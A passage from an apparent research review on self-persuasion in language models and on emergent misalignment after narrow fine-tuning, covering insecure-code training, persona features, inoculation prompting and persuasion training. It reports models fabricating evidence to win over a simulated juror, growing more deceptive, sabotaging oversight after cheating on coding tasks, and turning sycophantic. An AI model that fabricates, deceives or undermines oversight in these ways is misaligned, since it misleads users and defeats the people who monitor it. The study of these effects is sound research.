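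The second experiment had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and the other would help them more. In the rest, they simply ordered an essay. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
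| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The gap was about a third larger when the model had an apparent choice, but most of the effect occurred without one.

Dividing each gap by the spread of ratings within the groups gives effect sizes of 3.2 for ordered essays and 4.2 for chosen ones. Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous and say research on people does not find any this large. For comparison, the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides of a human debate was 0.26.

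These numbers exaggerate the difference between GPT-4o and people. All the ratings come from one model and vary mainly because it picks its words partly at random, whereas the ratings of 900 people would vary because they have different opinions of Putin. A smaller spread makes the same shift a larger effect size. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same shift in people would be an effect size of 1, which would still be large but not unheard of.

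### Does apparent choice matter?

Lehr and colleagues accept that a model may praise Putin after writing a positive essay because language models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text. They argue that this tendency shouldn't depend on whether the model chose the essay. In dissonance theory, choice matters because an order gives the writer an excuse for the essay. The researchers also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays, and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but they don't claim that it is conscious.

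However, it is doubtful that people show this effect. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) reports a repetition of the human experiment in 39 laboratories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who could choose whether to write in favour of higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitude than students who were required to. GPT-4o therefore matched the textbook result better than the students did. This could be because its training data included textbooks, where these experiments are standard material.

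The model could also be drawing a sensible inference about the character it is writing. Suppose 30 percent of writers admire Putin, and that with a free choice 80 percent of admirers and 20 percent of the others write a positive essay. Someone who freely chose to write a positive essay is then an admirer with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 percent. If everyone has to write a positive essay, the probability stays at 30 percent. A model that predicts well what a writer will say next should therefore rate Putin higher after a freely chosen essay, even if it has no discomfort to relieve.

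The difference might even come from the wording. A polite request and an order differ in more than the freedom they offer, and running the same prompts hundreds of times measures their effect precisely but doesn't show which difference caused it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in language models, warns of a similar problem in its own results. Some models were given personas described as "comfortable disagreeing with others", and they may have resisted group pressure because they took the description as an instruction. The Putin experiment would be more convincing if it used dozens of paraphrases of both the request and the order.

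Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether GPT-4o has to write the essay itself for its ratings to shift. They reran the first experiment three times, and in some conversations the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay's slant whoever had written it. This is good evidence that the basic shift does not require self-justification, but Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments do not explain its effect. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

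Authorship could still affect the size of the shift. *Jagged Judges* (2026) measured how often one model could argue another out of a verdict. In most conditions, Claude Opus succeeded 15 to 57 percentage points more often against models of its own family than against others. GPT-5.4 had a smaller and less consistent advantage, and in one test it did 19 points worse against its own family. So a model's own essay might be especially persuasive to it because the essay contains the kind of argument that works on that model.

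It is also unclear how many models behave like GPT-4o. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) looked for dissonance in several others, but used contradictory prompts instead of essays. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues simulated three classic experiments with Google's Gemma 2, including the one in which students describe a boring task as enjoyable. Without special instructions, the simulated participants did not change their attitudes in any condition.

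They did so only when the researchers added a series of questions based on a psychological theory. The version for dissonance theory asked whether the participant's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour conflicted, and then generated three ways to resolve any conflict. Even then, the researchers had to adjust the simulation by hand, for example because starting every participant in a café created extra conflicts when the setting didn't suit the character. A model can evidently act out dissonance when its prompt spells out the steps, but this is weak evidence that it would do so without them.

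### Debates that both sides expect to win

Human debaters become biased about the facts and also overconfident about their assigned side. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) looked for this overconfidence in ten models, which debated six policy motions in pairs. Each model gave three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one.

A model could have good reason to expect to beat a weaker opponent, so the researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself. In one version, they told it that its opponent was equally capable. In another, they told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. The average confidence was:

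| Opponent | After opening speech | After rebuttal | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually a different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copy of itself, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copy of itself, with the 50 percent chance stated | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win each debate, so average confidence should be 50 percent in every cell. In 61.7 percent of the debates in the first row, both sides finished more than 75 percent confident of winning. Telling the models that their chance of winning was 50 percent removed their initial overconfidence on average, but their confidence still rose by seven points during the debate, mostly between the first two speeches.

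Prasad and Nguyen cite a study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65 percent on average, almost the same as the 64.1 percent for models facing a copy of themselves. The debaters' answers varied much more, and Prasad and Nguyen suggest that people adjust their confidence to the situation better than models do. But the debaters faced opponents of differing ability, unlike a model facing its own copy, so some of the extra variation was probably justified.

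The models' rise in confidence during the debate seems less human. The debaters that Schwardmann and colleagues studied gained only about one point per side, which was not statistically significant, while models debating their copies gained 11 points. However, the two groups were asked different questions, since the human debaters estimated how their side would do in other rooms and the models estimated their own chances.

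A one-sided sample of arguments could explain why the models start out too confident, because they write their opening speech before they receive their opponent's. It doesn't easily explain why their confidence then rises, because their own side's share of the text falls. The text contains one of the model's own speeches and none of its opponent's at the first estimate, two and one at the second, and three and two at the third. The later speeches may have more influence because they answer the opponent's points, or the model may be continuing in the increasingly confident tone of a debater.

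The estimates are also somewhat ambiguous. The prompt described them as bets and told the models to think of them as dollars, although no money was at stake. Someone with a 60 percent chance of winning an even-odds bet could sensibly stake everything, so a large bet doesn't always mean a high probability. The payment rule in the human tournaments, by contrast, rewarded debaters for stating their real estimates.

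Overconfidence in these debates is fairly easy to reduce. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think about why they might win and why their opponent might, confidence rose by only three points. This suggests much of the rise depends on what the model writes and reads during the debate.

### Arguing for and against a prior belief

If sincere belief makes people more convincing, models might also argue better for positions they already hold. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models 300 questions without a settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times and then in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

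All four models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. The same was true when a model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent. This fits von Hippel and Trivers's claim that belief helps a speaker persuade. The apparent advantage is clearer than the tiny, statistically uncertain one for human debaters.

However, the judge may simply have shared the debaters' beliefs. In the debates where both sides spoke at the same time, it picked the same answer to a given question 84.5 percent of the time, whoever argued for it. Suppose the judge already favours one answer to each question and picks it 80 percent of the time, and a debater agrees with the judge on 75 percent of questions. When the debater argues for its own belief, it will win

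0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65,

or 65 percent of the time, even if its belief has no effect on how well it argues. When it argues against its belief, it will win 35 percent of the time. Making each model argue both sides doesn't solve this problem, because one side is easier for everyone. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's own beliefs probably played a substantial role. A better test would look only at questions on which the judge and the debater disagree.

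Comparing the arguments themselves suggests the opposite. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments, each pair written by a single model, with one argument for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which, and it tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more criticism of the opposing case. The researchers suggest that this may resemble human lying, which often produces longer and more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that an unpopular position needs more support, so a model defending one gives more evidence and answers more objections.

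When Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to argue, the models rarely argued against their stated beliefs. But when the researchers also described a judge who disagreed with the models, they often switched to the judge's side. The switch may have been purely strategic, as it would be for a lawyer, without changing what the models would say if asked privately.

### Models are poor copies of human listeners

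Similar averages can hide large differences in how people and models respond to arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used human results from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models each played the original poster and judged whether a reply had changed their view. Their judgments matched the real poster's only 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

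The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters, so their errors weren't just random. Purely emotional replies succeeded with 42 percent of posters, but with the models only 24 percent of the time. All eight models were also less likely to say that a reply had worked when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers. People typically show the opposite bias and think that others are easier to persuade than they are themselves.

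The test is hard, and a person guessing a stranger's reaction from two pieces of text might not do much better. It also measures how models respond to other people's arguments, not to their own. But it shows that a model can produce an average shift like that of humans for reasons unlike theirs, which makes a match like the 65 and 64 percent in the debates less impressive.

### Changes in context and changes in weights

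In all of these experiments, the model reads its earlier arguments as part of the conversation. The text that a model reads before it answers is called its context. If *P* is the probability that a model with weights θ gives an answer *y* to a question *x*, then the effect of a context *c* is

*P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *c*) − *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*).

Training replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′, and its effect on the answer in a new conversation is

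*P*<sub>θ′</sub>(*y* | *x*) − *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*).

The first difference can be large even when the second is zero. After GPT-4o has written a glowing essay about Putin, a new conversation without the essay starts from the same weights as before, whereas a person who has written one can't return to their earlier state.

Changes in context still matter in practice, including for newer models. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after they debated another model. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 percent. Each model also changed its choice of action in about 40 percent of cases. These shifts combine the effects of a model's own arguments and its opponent's, so they don't isolate self-persuasion.

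Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to the question did not consistently reduce the shifts, so the general slant of a text may influence a model as much as any particular argument. They did not test how long the shifts last. A product that saves notes from earlier conversations could bring the slanted text into later ones, but deleting the notes would remove it.

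These experiments can show that an outcome found in people also occurs in language models. After arguing for a position, a model often rates it more favourably, as people do. The experiments show much less about why this happens, because the model may be keeping its text consistent, imitating people or responding to signs that the user wanted a positive essay. They also can't show how rewarding a model for persuasion changes its weights, since they involve no reward.

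The two kinds of change could still be connected. In the courtroom game, the prosecutor can see its earlier messages when it writes its second and third. If those messages make it write more like a convinced prosecutor, and the juror finds conviction persuasive, training will reinforce writing that way. The model might then need a shorter and shorter one-sided conversation before it writes with conviction.

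### An experiment to connect them

An experiment could test this with several hundred yes-or-no questions that have known answers but mixed evidence. Researchers would randomly assign a side to each question and keep it the same throughout training. They would train one copy of a model to argue these sides, rewarding it for attitude change. A second copy would argue the same sides just as often, but its reward would depend on something irrelevant, such as message length. Comparing the two copies would separate the effect of rewarding persuasion from the effect of training on one-sided speeches.

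The researchers would then ask each copy, and the original model, how likely the assigned side is to be correct. They would ask in a new conversation, after the model has written a speech for that side, and after it has read a similar speech supplied by the user. Suppose the original model answers 50 percent on average in a new conversation and 62 percent after writing a speech. The trained copy could give several different patterns:

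| Trained copy in a new conversation | Trained copy after writing a speech | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | Training changed how the model argues but not what it says it believes |
| 50% | 74% | Training made the model easier to sway with its own speeches |
| 60% | 72% | Training left a lasting shift toward the assigned sides |

The last pattern would most resemble the human debaters whose beliefs still differed the next day. If the copy with the irrelevant reward also showed it, practice at arguing would be enough to explain it. The model's answers alone could not prove that it represents the facts differently, so researchers would also want to apply a truth probe fitted before training.

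The same data could show whether the conversation experiments, which are less expensive than training, help predict its results. Before training, the model's answers to some questions will shift a lot after it writes a speech, while its answers to others will hardly move. If the answers that shift most in conversation also change most after training, developers could use an experiment like the one with Putin essays to identify which beliefs are at risk. If there is no relationship, such experiments would be little help in predicting the effects of training, even if their results resemble those from humans.

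## Fine-tuning experiments on how far narrow training spreads

After training in the courtroom game, the models that Wei and colleagues studied also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice. The researchers did not test whether the models would lie when they had nobody to persuade, for example about whether software had passed its tests. Other experiments on this kind of spread have sometimes found that narrow training changes a model's behaviour on almost any subject. Nearly all of these experiments trained models on bad examples that researchers had prepared, rather than rewarding them for changing minds.

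### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for a flaw, and the replies didn't mention one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

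The models still behaved normally most of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 percent on a wider set of 48. The questions are mostly innocent, such as how to make a quick buck.

Two control groups helped to narrow down the cause. Models trained to answer the same requests with secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the broad misbehaviour, and the reason for writing it seemed to matter.

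One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that the training examples serve as evidence about who wrote them. Suppose 2 percent of programmers are malicious, and a hidden flaw appears in half of their replies but in only one in a thousand of everyone else's. A reply with a hidden flaw then comes from a malicious programmer with probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00098), or 91 percent. If the user asked for the flaw and any programmer would have supplied it, the probability stays at 2 percent. On this account, training on hidden flaws makes the model write more like a malicious person, whatever the subject. On the alternative, the accumulation account, the weight changes that produce insecure code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

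Giving the flaws an innocent purpose does not always prevent misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the same two datasets, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on hidden flaws, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on requested flaws. The first training step on hidden flaws did push the model further toward misaligned answers than the first step on requested flaws, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the push that both datasets shared.

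### Characters inside the network

If training does shift the model toward a bad character, its activations should contain some trace of that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on wrong advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every version became broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

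The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which is active in only some texts. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the training and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They added each of these to the original model's activations and checked whether the model's answers became misaligned. The feature with the strongest effect represented what they call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their bad behaviour.

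Nadaf tested whether bad behaviour can spread without such a character. Each reply was run through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt had described the speaker. The differences for four unrelated topics shared a small set of directions (a subspace).

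Nadaf removed this subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, then an activation vector *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*.

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the two-dimensional activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing the subspace from the fine-tuned model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

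These numbers are striking, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training examples. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to play any bad character. If so, the result doesn't show that the broad misbehaviour can be separated from the narrow kind. When the subspace was removed only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. All the results come from a single model. In persuasion training, losing the narrow behaviour might be welcome, because a developer doesn't want the prosecutor to fabricate in court either, but the developer would need to check that the model could still argue a case well.

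Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where these characters come from in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They made four open models misaligned by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, then added individual features to versions trained on good advice. One feature, for a "harmful jailbreak persona", made 62 percent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. The strongest feature in Llama, labelled "propagandistic praise", made 25 percent of its answers misaligned, and the strongest in Qwen, labelled "Machiavellian strategist", made 16 percent misaligned.

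In at least some models, features related to manipulating people can produce malicious answers on other subjects. Training in persuasion could therefore spread into general misbehaviour, but nobody has checked whether rewarding a model for changing people's attitudes strengthens these features.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found fictional villains, stories of domination and control, and a lot of sarcastic commentary, much of it from blogs and fan pages. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers a third of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini was used to turn the same material into questions and answers, fine-tuning on them produced coherent models with misalignment rates of up to 11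 percent. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect.

The form of the training text therefore seems to matter as well as its content. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may give the assistant's role a character that the model already learned in pretraining, instead of teaching the model a new one. In reinforcement learning for persuasion, the model trains on replies that a model wrote in conversation, which is the form that worked in their experiments.

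### Damage to the ability to play characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and answer 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o originally chose an endpoint of the scale 19 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent after training on insecure code and 48 percent after training on secure code.

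The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character. Across four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 percent after training on insecure code and 60 percent after training on secure code, so most of the drop comes from fine-tuning on code, whether or not it is insecure. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, but the difference from secure code was clear only in the final layers.

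When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply becomes a villain. Costa and Vicente think a model can both shift toward a darker character and lose its distinct characters.

The two ideas imply different outcomes for persuasion training. If training selects a pushy salesperson, the model's other behaviour should fit that character. If it blurs the boundaries between characters, a prosecutor's habits could turn up in roles where they make no sense, and the model would be harder to predict.

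### Dishonesty from a few bad examples

The questions in the original experiments mostly test for malice, but the more likely danger with persuasion training is dishonesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured dishonesty with parts of the MASK benchmark, which compares what a model claims under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. Training Llama-3.1-8B on wrong mathematics lowered its honesty score for providing facts from 56.9 to 34.3. Training it on insecure code lowered its score for resisting disinformation from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics did not lower that score.

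Small amounts of bad data sometimes made models less honest. When 1 percent of an otherwise ordinary training set was bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25 percent lower than the original model's, and Llama's was 8 percent lower. Llama's results on another test, DeceptionBench, were less consistent. Its deception rate was 25.7 percent after ordinary training, 21.1 percent with 5 percent bad advice, and 30.6 percent with 30 percent bad advice, then fell again with 50 percent.

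Hu and colleagues simulated users seeking support from an AI therapist. Biased users wanted approval for harmful choices, such as going back to heavy drinking. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the conversations users rated highest. When 10 percent of users were biased, the fine-tuned model's deception rate was 30.5 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for the original model.

That comparison overstates the biased users' effect. Training with no biased users had already raised the rate to 27.9 percent, so the biased users added 2.6 points. The published percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the difference is four or five answers. With 20 percent biased users the rate was lower, at 28.8 percent, but it reached 36.5 percent when all users were biased. On MASK, a minority of biased users did lower honesty scores. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval from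 many biased users makes a model less honest, and weaker evidence that a small minority is enough.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and found that it gave misaligned answers mostly when the prompt resembled the training data. On other prompts, it did so less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the training examples were insecure code. But asking the model to format its answer as a Python string produced 22 percent misaligned answers with just 20 percent insecure code.

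These results could be compatible, because MASK pressures the model to lie, while the ordinary questions give it no particular reason to misbehave. The projects also used different models and different bad examples. A developer who wants to know how persuasion training changed a model should therefore test it both under pressure and with prompts that resemble the training.

### Training that permits the bad behaviour

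If an innocent purpose can limit how far the effects of training on insecure code spread, developers could supply one. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

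In a simple example from Tan and colleagues, a model is trained on solutions to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals. The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. This prevented most of the broad misalignment, although the trained model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. A longer instruction, which told the model that its code often had a subtle error, also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not.

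Their explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning. For a single choice between possible outputs, training pushes up the logit of the supplied output in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that output. If the instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.90, the push shrinks from 0.99 to 0.10.

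Wichers and colleagues ran the inoculation experiment closest to persuasion. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 replies from the ChangeMyView forum, selected for being both persuasive and toxic. Training with four of the five instructions they tried, such as one asking for a "very mean and disrespectful response", made the model's replies less abusive than training without an instruction and asking for good behaviour afterward. A judge model also rated the replies slightly more persuasive. The researchers didn't check whether the replies were true, and they trained the model to imitate successful persuaders, without rewarding it for changing minds.

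The method is sensitive to wording. In a test of sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues got good results by telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. They found that instructions tend to inoculate better if they bring out more of the bad behaviour before training.

This creates a difficulty for reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples. Instructing the model to invent evidence would make it do so more often, and the reward could then reinforce those inventions. In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model replies to one prompt, and the algorithm then updates the weights as if the reply had answered a more permissive prompt. They report that this reduces specification gaming, where a model exploits the gap between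 what a reward measures and what the developer wants.

In the courtroom game, the prosecutor could argue under instructions to be honest and then be trained under instructions that allow it to invent evidence. Wei and colleagues mention both methods but tested neither. Their instructions required honesty in both steps. If Tan and colleagues' explanation is right, that requirement could make fabrication spread further, because inventing evidence against instructions is more surprising than inventing it with permission.

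Training prompts that permit the bad behaviour can also confine it to certain contexts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o did so only 0.3 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also misbehaved under some harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

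Training on the model's own replies, as reinforcement learning does, may reduce this problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When later tests included that instruction, 22 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the model had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 12 percent if it had trained on its own. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the instruction was similar or opposite. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

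Bad behaviour that returns in settings resembling training is a serious limitation for persuasion, because a sales assistant is used mostly in those settings. Inoculation might stop it from fabricating when someone asks for medical advice but not when it talks to customers.

### A tactic, a character or general dishonesty

Rewarding a model for changing people's attitudes could teach it a narrow tactic, such as inventing evidence when a listener is hard to convince. It could teach the model to take on the character of a dishonest salesperson, who also flatters and exaggerates in ordinary conversation but keeps accurate accounts. Or it could make the model generally dishonest, so that it lies even about things unrelated to persuasion.

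The spread of fabrication to selling houses and giving nutrition advice shows that the habit isn't tied to courtrooms. It doesn't distinguish between the other possibilities, since all of them would lead the model to fabricate in any persuasive role. Nor can the remaining studies settle the question, because they trained models on something else:

| Study | What the model learned from | Where the researchers looked for spread |
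|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Reward for shifting a simulated juror's belief | Two other persuasive roles |
| Betley and colleagues | Examples of insecure code | Unrelated questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Examples of bad advice, and reward for wrong answers | Unrelated questions |
| Nadaf | Examples of bad advice and insecure code | Unrelated questions |
| Vetter and colleagues | Examples of bad advice, and web documents | Unrelated questions |
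| Costa and Vicente | Examples of insecure code and bad advice | Questionnaires answered in character |
| Hu and colleagues | Examples of wrong answers, and conversations that simulated users liked | Honesty under pressure |

Prepared bad examples all suggest a bad author, whereas a reward for persuasion also reinforces sound arguments that an honest advocate would make. But the evidence of a bad author grew during training, and by the end almost every conversation with the stubborn juror contained a fabrication. The prosecutor's role explains some of the model's behaviour, such as leaving out evidence for the defence, but not inventing a witness.

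Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in four subjects, and it became misaligned in many of them although it saw no bad examples except its own. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. But that model was rewarded for being wrong, whereas a model trained on the juror's belief is rewarded for convincing the juror and gets the same reward if it does so honestly.

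Another experiment by Wang and colleagues, on models that cheated in real coding tasks, is a closer comparison. There, as in the courtroom, cheating can earn a reward meant for something else. The models did not become broadly misaligned, but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. If persuasion training works the same way, we should expect it to spread dishonesty more widely than malice.

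The inference account helps explain why more persuasion training alone might not determine how far its effects spread. Suppose that, before training, a model gives 90 percent weight to an honest author, 8 percent to one who lies only when persuading people, and 2 percent to one who lies in every context. The honest author fabricates in 1 percent of trials and each of the others in 60 percent. After one fabrication, the weights are 13, 70 and 17 percent. After ten fabrications, the honest author has almost no weight, but the author who lies only when persuading is still four times as likely as the one who lies in every context, because the two behave identically in court.

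In this simplified picture, the result depends on how common each kind of liar was in the pretraining text and on what else the model learns during training. Suppose the training also includes ten accurate reports on tasks where nobody needs persuading. If the persuader reports accurately 95 percent of the time and the general liar 50 percent, the ratio in favor of the persuader rises from 4 to about 2,450. Including accurate reports should therefore help confine the dishonesty to persuasion. But the model would still lie when trying to persuade someone, much as GPT-4o behaved well until a prompt asked for a Python string.

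Researchers could start to answer the question by testing the existing courtroom models. They could run MASK on them, ask them to report on failed tasks, and measure flattery in ordinary conversation. The models trained with penalties for misaligned strategies would be a useful comparison because they were trained on the same game but fabricated less.

### People who argue assigned sides

The experiments on human persuaders hardly test whether arguing assigned sides makes people generally dishonest. Debaters and lawyers do it for years and don't seem to become so, and that impression may well be correct. But Schwardmann and colleagues measured debaters' beliefs, confidence and donations, and did not check whether they lied or cheated outside the tournament. The advisers that Chen and Gesche studied kept giving biased advice after their bonus ended, but only about the same three gambles.

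The evidence about models is just as limited. It comes mainly from one study of small models, which tested for spread only on two other persuasive tasks. Neither set of experiments can support a firm claim that people confine their dishonesty to one setting while models don't.

However, there are reasons to expect debaters to differ from the courtroom models. Arguing an assigned side is no sign of bad character, because the rules of debating give debaters an innocent reason to do it, much as the teaching purpose gave an innocent reason for writing insecure code. Debaters also spend most of their time outside debates, among people who expect them to be honest, whereas the courtroom models did nothing but persuade jurors during their reinforcement learning.

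Arguing one side also differs from making things up. A closer human comparison for the courtroom models would be debaters who kept winning by inventing statistics nobody could check. It is much less obvious that those people would stay honest elsewhere.

### Predicting the spread from human traits

A model may start to fabricate for reasons unrelated to human psychology, but this could still lead to other behaviors that accompany lying in people. A salesperson may lie to customers because of greed, lack of money or pressure from a manager. A model needs none of these motives, because training makes fabrications more common when they earn higher scores. But the model has learned from text in which people who lie to customers also tend to flatter them, hide mistakes and blame others. If its network represents these traits together, strengthening one may strengthen the rest.

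Researchers could test this by asking people, before training a model to persuade, which traits they would expect in a salesperson who invents evidence. After training, they could check whether those traits increased more than others, and more than in a model trained with an irrelevant reward. If so, knowing which traits go together in people would help predict how far the change spreads, but it would not show what causes it.

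A model may draw on what it has learned about characters in text rather than about real salespeople. The documents that activated harmful features in Vetter and colleagues' study included many descriptions of fictional villains. Fiction probably contains more salesmen who are dishonest in every part of life than salesmen who exaggerate at work but are honest at home. A model that has learned this stereotype could therefore become more dishonest than a typical human persuader.

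Narrow training can spread in ways that don't resemble any human character. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, which few people would take as a sign of malice. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When a user then mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. Tests of a persuasion-trained model should therefore include both situations that would tempt a dishonest person to lie and prompts that share superficial details with the training, such as a numbered list of evidence or a listener who reports a probability.
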